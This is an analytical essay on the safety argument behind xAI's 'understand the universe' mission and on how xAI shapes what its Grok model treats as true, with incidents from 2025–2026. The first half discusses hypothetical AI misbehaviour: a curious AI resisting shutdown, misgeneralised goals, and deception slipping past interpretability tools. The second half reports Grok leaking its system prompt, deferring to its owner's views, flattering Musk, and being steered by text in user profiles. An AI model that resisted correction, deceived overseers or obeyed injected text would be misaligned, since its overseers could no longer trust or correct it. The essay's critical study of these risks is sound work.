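When xAI announced itself on 12 July 2023, its website listed the company's goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk’s new AI company aims to ‘understand the universe’*. Two days later, Musk and his founding team held a live audio event on Twitter. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, reported that he wanted a good AGI whose "overarching purpose" was "just trying to understand the universe".

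These words don't specify whether humans or the AI would do the understanding. xAI later described its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe", which suggests that the AI would be an instrument for human scientists, like a telescope. Musk's safety argument depends on the AI itself aiming to understand. If xAI built only a very good instrument, the mission would not make it safe, because a careless laboratory could use it as easily as a careful one.

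### How curiosity would protect people

Musk's first argument is that an AI built to want above all to understand the universe would rather see humanity continue than destroy it. To understand the universe, the AI would have to be curious about everything in it, including people. In Musk's view, a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

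Musk preferred a truth-seeking AI to one programmed with morality, because then "you have to ask whose morality". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this remark in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) and sympathises with it. He finds it creepy when a company gives an AI one culture's values, and he worries that this could shut off moral progress. But he points out that Musk would still be deciding the AI's goal. A company that picks curiosity over kindness has made a moral choice for everyone, even if "curiosity" sounds more neutral.

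### Why truth looks easier to specify than goodness

Training an AI to seek truth still has a serious argument in its favor, which is that a developer can reward accuracy without settling people's moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion, for example, can agree about whether it rained yesterday.

Suppose an AI forecasts rain with probability p, and its developer scores the forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. If the AI's evidence supports a 70 per cent chance of rain, its average score will be:

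0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

This is lowest when p is 0.7, which gives 0.21. An exaggerated forecast of 0.9 gives 0.25, so the AI does best by reporting what its evidence supports. The developer only needs to know whether it rained to score the forecast, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for scoring goodness.

Musk made the same point less formally in February 2026, when Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him. "Reality is the best verifier," he said. For example, a rocket with a design error explodes even if its engineers believe the design is sound.

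Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people. If it designed an engine too complicated for any engineer to understand, a test firing would show whether the engine worked, but not whether the AI had described it truthfully or added something nobody asked for. Honesty is easy to define as saying only what one believes, but to check it, a developer has to compare the AI's statements with its beliefs.

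Musk's answer was to build better "debuggers" that trace an error or an attempted deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would help a great deal if they worked. But in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that Musk would also train models on what the tools found. That would be risky because penalising the deceptions a debugger catches also favours models whose deceptions it misses.

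An AI that can act can also improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. xAI's summary of its launch event, reproduced in the forum post *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, describes the aim as minimising the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, but could reduce it to zero by rigging the coin. People are much less predictable than coins, and Mowshowitz notes that humanity's future is easiest to predict if humanity goes "nowhere".

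A developer could reward surprise instead, but an AI that seeks surprise can be distracted by randomness. In 2018, researchers rewarded a software agent for finding things it couldn't predict and put it in a maze with a television that showed random images. The agent became much slower at finding its way through the maze, because the next image was always a surprise. Later methods partly avoid this problem, for example by rewarding an agent for what it learns. But an AI's curiosity would protect people only if it was defined so that people ranked above both an empty solar system and an endless stream of random images. Somebody at xAI would have to write in that preference, which would be much closer to a moral judgement than Musk suggests.

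Even if xAI defined the AI's goal well, training might instil a different one. Alexander imagines an AI that developers reward whenever it acts curiously. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. Its actual aim could be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, the surest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system. Training would not have corrected this aim, because the rewarded behaviour fitted both it and the intended one. Alexander writes that this problem is no worse for xAI than for any other developer, but he expects parts of Musk's strategy to make it harder to solve in practice. For example, companies can practise on AI that follows orders while it does office work, but they get less practice with AI that pursues its own curiosity. xAI's products have so far been fairly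 ordinary assistants, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the system Musk describes.

### Interesting animals

Alexander writes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might study human happiness until it had learned enough, then move on to something else. It might also decide that simulated people took fewer resources to study than real ones.

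When Patel pointed out that people have not tried to expand chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had created protected zones instead. That is true, but chimpanzees are endangered, and they have no say when people redraw a reserve's boundaries. For decades, American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis because they are so similar to people. The US government's medical research agency decided in 2015 to end its support for such work. Researchers still had questions, but many people had come to believe that the experiments were wrong, and this moral concern did more for the chimpanzees than curiosity had.

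To study humanity, an AI might also need far fewer people than there are. A random sample of n people gives a percentage with a margin of error of roughly 1/√n, so a thousand people are enough to get within about 3 percentage points, and a million to get within 0.1. Musk could reply that a sample can't show what eight billion people will do together over the next thousand years, because that is a single event that can only be observed by letting it happen.

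Musk's second reply is that an AI would gain little by eliminating humanity. He told Patel that it would get only a minuscule number of extra robots and would lose all the information associated with people. The arithmetic supports him, since Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI spread across the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and give up almost no energy.

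But such an AI would start on Earth, where the factories, power stations and chips are, so in its early years people would be in its way. Musk also compares humanity with identical robots, but Patel suggested that the AI could build a million different varieties. To show that the AI would keep people, Musk needs to show that they are more interesting than anything it could make from the same materials, which is much harder than showing that they are more interesting than rocks.

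### Knowledge and aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, an AI could become much better at reasoning without coming to care about anything new. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that an AI trained on human writing is likely to have bizarre goals.

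The thesis undermines the hope that an AI would come to care about people simply by learning the truth about them. But it doesn't refute Musk's whole plan. If good aims don't come automatically with intelligence, a developer has to choose some, and Musk has chosen one.

David Hume made a related point in the 1730s. He noticed that moral writers moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. An AI might know how many people will drown if it closes a dam, how much electricity it will gain, and how the survivors will feel. To deduce that it should keep the dam open, it also needs a premise such as "drowning people is wrong", or an aim that the drowning would frustrate. Hume's point is about logical inference, whereas Bostrom's is about which minds could exist.

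Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, which a sufficiently good truth-seeker would discover along with the facts of physics. If they are right, and if anyone who fully understands a moral fact is moved to act on it, Musk's plan is much better than it looks. But both claims are controversial, and he needs both. Discovering moral facts may not be enough to make an AI act on them, just as a con artist may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

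To support the objection, Patel said that Nazi and Soviet physicists had discovered real physics. Musk answered that scientists who are stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He said Wernher von Braun, for example, had been on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but released him after about two weeks, and he went back to developing the V-2 missile, which concentration-camp prisoners assembled. Patel's own example, Werner Heisenberg, never joined the Nazi party. A better example would have been Pascual Jordan, who helped create quantum mechanics, joined the party in 1933 and became a storm trooper.

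If a truth-seeking scientist will work for whoever controls the laboratory, as Musk concedes in his answer, then truth-seeking doesn't determine whom an AI would serve.

### Telescopes, power and staying switched on

An AI that wants knowledge also has reason to want larger telescopes, more computers and more energy to run them, because it could learn more with them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because minds with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. Alexander imagines a curious superintelligence taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

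Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the same conclusion more bluntly in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. This argument is persuasive for an AI with only one aim. An AI that also cared about people might leave them resources it could have used to find truths, but then its concern for them, rather than its love of truth, would be protecting them.

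Musk accepts part of this reasoning and regards it as an advantage. "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist," he told Patel, and he concluded that an AI with xAI's mission would want to increase the lifespan and scale of intelligence. By the same logic, the AI would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It might allow a shutdown if it expected a better successor to continue the work, but it would have strong reason to resist if its operators wanted to shut it down because they had changed their minds about the mission.

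### The argument from honesty

Musk has another, stronger argument that doesn't depend on curiosity. According to xAI's summary, he said at the launch that it was very dangerous to teach an AI to lie, or to train it not to say what it thinks is true. In February 2026, he told Patel that developers who make an AI politically correct may give it incompatible axioms, which could make it "go insane and do terrible things".

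Musk illustrated this with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so in Musk's telling it decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie, but Mowshowitz thinks the story is about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Musk's version of the plot fits that reading at least as well as his own.

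Language models learn from text full of contradictions and still work most of the time. Contradictions are disastrous in formal logic, where anyone who accepts both a statement and its opposite can prove anything, but language models don't work by deducing everything from a list of axioms.

A 2025 experiment is better evidence for Musk's concern. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave alarming answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a lesson, the effect nearly vanished. The code was the same, so the effect seems to have depended on the assistant appearing to harm someone who trusted it.

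This suggests that training a model to deceive people in one narrow area can damage its behaviour in others, though it doesn't show that training a model to be tactful does the same. Musk tends to treat political correctness, silence and lying as one problem, but a pharmacist who refuses to explain how to poison someone hasn't lied. A developer can likewise train an AI to decline a question openly without training it to say anything false.

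Musk also worried in 2023 that teaching an AI to be good makes it easy to flip into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Alexander found little evidence for it, since ChatGPT showed no sign of flipping even though OpenAI had trained it hard against Nazism. The later experiment makes the worry more plausible. But Alexander also replied that curiosity could flip too and produce an AI that preferred moon dust to cities, and that objection still holds.

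Honesty helps people keep authority over an AI, because they depend on what it reports and can't correct a fault that it hides. They also need the AI to accept correction, which honesty doesn't guarantee, since an honest AI could openly state that it intended to ignore the off switch.

### Beauty, consciousness and SpaceX's employees

Musk has since added to the original argument. Around the start of December 2025, he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity mattered most for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). Quotewise, a collection of quotations, attributes to him an undated explanation that truth will keep AI from going insane, curiosity will foster humanity, and a sense of beauty will make the future great. A sense of beauty might lead an AI to protect coral reefs and cathedrals, but it is less obvious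 that it would lead an AI to protect plain-looking people who live in ugly towns. A developer who wants to teach beauty also has to decide whose taste to use.

By February 2026, Musk was emphasising the spread of intelligence and consciousness. He told Patel that understanding requires intelligence and, he thought, consciousness, so an AI with xAI's mission would spread both as widely as possible and in many forms. He wanted humans to be "along for the ride". But if AI systems are conscious, as he seems to expect, they could fill the galaxy with consciousness without any people, and humanity's future would depend on how much the AI valued variety.

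SpaceX kept the mission after it acquired xAI that month, but its prospectus lists it as only one of several aims. In August, Musk told staff that understanding the universe had been part of SpaceX's purpose from the start, although for years the company had described its ultimate goal as enabling people to live on other planets. *Understand the Universe*, a page by SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, uses the old slogan as its title but gives the mission as "to build AI tools that assist researchers in solving complex challenges". The company wrote the page for people who live near its data centre in Memphis, so the wording may not be a deliberate change of policy, but it describes tools for people and doesn't mention an AI with its own curiosity.

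In October, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", Musk said that SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI, but he set no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). Used this way, "super intelligence" covers every AI system, including ones far less capable than the superintelligence that Musk's safety argument concerns.

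Musk's argument changed at a meeting for all SpaceX staff, a recording of which the company posted on 11 August 2026. *马斯克最新SpaceX讲话全文* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) is a full Chinese translation. Musk said people would eventually be unable to control AI because it would be too clever. He compared it to a very gifted child, whose parents can still pass on values they believe are good. He described SpaceX's staff as some of the best people on Earth in ability, morality and kindness, and said he wanted an AI that came from those qualities and cared for humanity.

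Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok would learn from all of the company's information, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). "In a way, it will be trained on you," he said, and he called them the AI's parents. In 2023, he had objected to programming morality because it raised the question of whose morality to use. His remarks to the staff suggest that he would now use the morality of SpaceX's employees.

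Parents have advantages that these employees lack. A baby shares its parents' biology, including much of their capacity for affection, and depends on them for years. Teachers, friends and courts also influence the child. An AI trained on a rocket company's messages would learn a lot about valves and launch schedules. But as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "a predictor of birds does not become a bird", and the AI might likewise learn to imitate kind colleagues without caring about anyone.

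The staff wouldn't have a parent's authority over Grok either. An engineer whose emails help to train Grok has no say in what it learns from them and can't correct it when it behaves badly. The Free Press Journal reported that SpaceX hasn't said which of the staff's messages it will use or how it will protect their privacy.

### Survival without control

If Musk's argument held, people would survive but wouldn't run the world. He told Patel that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". By August, he was telling staff that a billionfold difference was easy to predict and a trillionfold one quite likely. His model of a good outcome is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where people live in great comfort and AIs called Minds make most of the important decisions.

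Life in the Culture would be far better than extinction, and many people might choose it over their present lives. But its citizens would keep their comforts only as long as the Minds wanted them to. Anyone who disliked a decision could complain or move away, but couldn't vote the Minds out.

Under Musk's plan, xAI would set the AI's aims early, through training. After that, the AI would become too capable for anyone to correct, including Musk. Alexander contrasts this with an AI that follows orders. If Musk told such an AI to be curious and it began to cut people up, he could tell it to stop, but he couldn't take the decision back if he had made curiosity the AI's deepest aim.

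Whoever gave orders to an obedient superintelligence could become a dictator, which Alexander thinks Musk is trying to avoid. But several people or institutions could share the power to give orders, or many people could have separate obedient systems under the law, which Alexander considers more likely to go well. Courts and elections could then still correct a mistake. Musk's plan would prevent a dictatorship by leaving no one in control, so people could not later change the aim xAI had chosen.

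Musk once feared something like this. In 2014, he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that he now thought humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety.

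### Building it first, and slowing down

Musk gave a similar message in August 2026, when he first addressed the staff of Cursor, the programming-tool business that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. No recording seems to be public, but Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, summarised an account that The Information had obtained from five unnamed insiders. Musk reportedly said that AI would certainly become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. He also said that xAI had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing.

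Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control the AI, it makes no difference who builds it first. One can answer with Musk's comparison of the AI to a gifted child. Parents can't control their child as an adult, but how they raised the child may still matter. Similarly, a company could want to be first so that it can choose the AI's values.

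That makes his position coherent, but it also assumes that the values a company instils will last as the AI becomes vastly more intelligent, and that SpaceX would choose better values than its competitors. Making the values last is an unsolved technical problem. Every laboratory can claim that its own values are better, and if they all act on that claim, they will all hurry to build the AI first. At xAI's launch, Kyle Kosic, one of its founding engineers, said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". He wanted xAI to add competition, which is a rather different purpose from having to build uncontrollable AI before anyone else.

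Musk has also repeatedly supported slower development. In March 2023, less than four months before he launched xAI, he signed a call for a six-month pause. At the launch, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. In September 2026, about a month after he urged SpaceX to win, he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

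It is consistent for Musk to prefer that everyone slow down and still race if the others won't. But a joint slowdown would also give a company that is behind time to catch up, so his support for one is weak evidence that he would accept limits if he were ahead.

Musk made his most specific proposal in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported that he wanted leading developers to give one another a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company failed to act on a problem another had raised. Early access would at least let people outside SpaceX examine Grok before its release. Two weeks might be enough to find a dangerous skill, but it is very little time to learn whether an AI that seems curious about people would let them turn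 it off.

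## Who decides what counts as true in Grok

Training can only reward an AI for finding the truth if a person or a test has identified which answers are true. Running a rocket engine shows whether its design works, but most questions people ask Grok have no comparable test. xAI's staff therefore decide what Grok treats as true by choosing what it learns, who grades it, what instructions it receives and what it reads.

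### How a developer shapes a model's facts

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it tends to repeat the claims that appear there most often. A developer can therefore influence the model by choosing which documents to include and how many times to show them. Musk distrusts the usual training material. In a July 2025 post reproduced by the technology site Maginative, he complained that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense and not much in the middle. A month earlier, he had said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result, which would require someone to decide what counted as an error. xAI doesn't publish its training data, and the weights it has released for older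 Grok models don't reveal it.

Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train software to imitate their choices so that it can grade millions more. Under a standard version of this method, with two possible answers A and B:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × (share of graders who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)^k

Here k measures how hard the training pushes the model towards the graders' preferences. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers about a disputed crime statistic, and 70 per cent of graders prefer answer A. If k is 4, the odds become about 30 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 97 per cent of the time. Users will hardly ever see the answer that the other 30 per cent of graders preferred. Whoever recruits and briefs the graders therefore has a lot of power. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told its graders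 in training documents to look out for "woke ideology". Outsiders normally see such documents only when somebody leaks them.

Graders can also reward persuasiveness over accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a test of 19 models on more than 700 political issues in which training and prompting made the models more persuasive but less accurate.

An employee can change a model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in minutes without retraining the model. Outsiders can read the prompt if the developer publishes it or if the model repeats it when asked.

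Many models also search before they answer. The developer chooses the search tools and how they rank results. Grok can search X, which the same company owns. Users can often see which pages Grok opened, but not why the search tool ranked those pages first.

Users of the Grok Bot agent may not know whose model they are consulting. Musk wrote in autumn 2026 that SpaceX would use the best model for each task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), the agent's documentation is inconsistent about whether users can see which model answered.

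### The incidents of 2025

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction that Grok should "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users of X soon found it because Grok would repeat its instructions to anyone who asked. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). xAI withdrew the instruction after complaints. Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

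On 14 May, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. Musk, who grew up there, had promoted similar claims. The replies were public, so users noticed almost at once. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok's account on X, which directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement in IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI didn't name the person who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing website, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust that month, and The Decoder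 noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

The most notorious case began over the 4 July weekend, when xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". US senators complained that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

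xAI traced the posts to a software update on the night of 7 July that had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised, removed the old code and published new instructions. It also seems to have dropped the line about political incorrectness from Grok 3, but the programmer Simon Willison soon found a similar line in the new Grok 4.

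Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Another user asked a similar question, saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead, and got "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit with a long comparison of the two sides. The Decoder reported similar searches for Musk's views on abortion and immigration.

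The instructions that Willison obtained did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion because it could identify him as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If that explanation is right, an owner can influence a model's answers even when nobody has instructed the model to follow the owner's views.

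The problem continued after the new instruction. In November 2025, Grok generated extravagant praise of Musk, including a claim that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating it. In August 2026, users manipulated Grok into posting offensive claims about Musk by putting text in their X profiles, IBTimes UK reported.

### The published instructions

xAI's promise to publish its instructions put it ahead of most competitors. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text for its Grok products. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google or Meta for their leading systems. Anthropic published the instructions for its apps.

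Publishing Grok's instructions only helps if the public text matches what the model receives. xAI blamed the July posts partly on an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this wording had never appeared in the published instructions. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating the updates.

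The public copy has since fallen further behind. In September 2026, SpaceXAI updated other code on its GitHub page, but it had last updated the instructions on 18 November 2025. It had released newer models in the meantime, including Grok 4.5. These models could be using the 2025 instructions, but the company has more likely stopped publishing the current ones.

### Grok's political leaning

Studies of Grok's politics disagree, partly because they test different things. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races for Congress and governor. It asked three times about each race, through the interfaces that software developers use, with search switched on and an instruction not to hedge. The table uses the counts in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*:

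| Recommendation | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When it chose between the two main parties, Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time, while GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent. Grok picked the Republican even in most heavily Democratic districts (47 of 72), according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included X in 41 per cent of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent, alongside nonpartisan sites.

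When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That suggests the search results mattered, but listing the candidates may also have had an effect. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of hidden text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. The text may only have described the search tool. The companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, which is arguably the truthful response, because no fact makes one candidate right for every voter.

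*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared Grok with five other models on 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election. Grok's positions correlated least with those of the other models, at 0.627 on average. Grok supported repealing the country's gender recognition law more strongly than the other models did, scoring +1.92 against their average of +0.79. Two right-wing parties scored +2. Grok leaned against creating a third legal gender, at −0.46, while the other models favored it, at +0.83 on average.

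Grok fares better in other tests. Vetto tested political neutrality in 54 scenarios in which a simulated user pressured the model for 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 passed 72 per cent of the time, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 34 per cent. The judges were four AI models, which Vetto warns may have political biases of their own. In a *Washington Post* test in June 2026, Grok leaned further right than other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that evaluators rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

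These findings can all be true, because they come from different versions of Grok and because a model that stays neutral under pressure from a user might still favour one party when it has to pick a candidate. Chatbots also adjust their political answers to what the questioner seems to believe, so the answers to a researcher's questionnaire may differ from those a committed Republican or Democrat would get.

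### Grok as a fact-checker on X

A model can lean to one side and still get its facts right. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, is the largest study of Grok's fact-checking. It covers 1,671,841 requests that people made on X to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time, so these figures are better than they sound. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than Grok's public account did, so xAI may have had a better fact-checker than the one most people were using.

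Grok also responds much faster than Community Notes, the alternative on X. Volunteers write these notes to correct posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. Volunteers wrote no notes for 84.4 per cent of the posts, and X displayed notes on only 968, typically 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. So for most of these posts, the only check X itself offered came from Grok, which belongs to X's owner.

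Grok's quick answers can be wrong when news is still developing. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok failed during the fighting of June 2025, giving conflicting verdicts on an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The publication Indicator advises against trusting Grok on any single claim about breaking news or images of conflict, but adds that research suggests it may be right more often than wrong overall and may be improving.

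Grok did well on slower-moving subjects. The Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* examined the February 2025 election and found that Grok relied heavily on media sources. Five months after the election, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right, so the difference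 came from the politicians' ideology rather than their party. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no extra bias, which is good evidence against crude favouritism towards his allies.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four AI models, including Grok, to judge the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grokipedia's articles were favourable to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, but less so to those with socially liberal views. Grok itself aligned more closely with Wikipedia than with Grokipedia, which suggests that Grokipedia's slant may come more from its instructions and sources than from Grok's training.

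Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ in the sources they cite. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares 200 pairs of their articles on core topics, collected in September 2026. Grokipedia had the smaller share of academic sources in 88 per cent of the pairs. It also cited proportionally less journalism. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6 per cent of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors wrote that blacklist, so the comparison can't establish which encyclopedia is more accurate, but it does show that they apply different standards of evidence.

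Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, which Grok accepts or rejects. That process stopped without announcement on about 24 April 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Grok had been approving 76.5 per cent of factual corrections. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including an uncontroversial one about SpaceX's stock market listing. The public log also listed some edits as rejected even though their wording appeared in the articles. Монахова reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that updates resumed in late September.

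Wikipedia's editors also have biases, but anyone can read their arguments, see each change and challenge it. Grokipedia's readers could not correct articles for five months, and they never learned why.

### Truth-seeking in federal contracts

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the Hitler posts, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, it must not favour what the order calls "ideological dogmas", such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan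 judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Under the order, each agency judges the models it buys, following guidance issued in December 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office. The order created no independent tester. Vendors can show compliance largely through documents, such as their instructions and test results, without handing over the weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Officials who answer to the president therefore decide whether a model is truthful, including on questions about the president.

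They have little to guide them on contested subjects. Brookings points out that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines. The rule also makes a broad exception for judgements that users can readily see. A secret instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump would probably break the rule, but a vendor that published the same instruction could argue that it complied.

### Faults, or the owner's version of the truth

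One explanation of Grok's record is that xAI has a sound aim and has made mistakes in pursuing it. The incidents of February to July 2025 had different causes, including unapproved edits, a software error and an inference by the model. xAI corrected each within days and usually explained what had happened. Grok's answers have also contradicted Musk often enough to annoy him, which would be surprising if the company only wanted Grok to repeat his views.

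But Musk's annoyance is also the best evidence for the less flattering view that "truth" in Grok means whatever the person in control accepts. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", accused Grok of parroting the media and said he was working on it. In July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. *The New York Times* later reported that the next day's version instead named low birth rates, one of Musk's long-standing concerns.

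Someone had to judge which threat is the biggest, because no measurement could have settled it. Other questions have answers that Musk has no say in, such as whether a court issued a ruling or a company sold shares. Grok also agrees with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agree with one another, which would not be possible if its answers merely followed his opinions. The owner has the most influence where answering requires choosing which sources to trust, how to weigh them and what to leave out, as most political questions do. Any developer has to set some standard for these questions, but at xAI Musk has been able to change it overnight.

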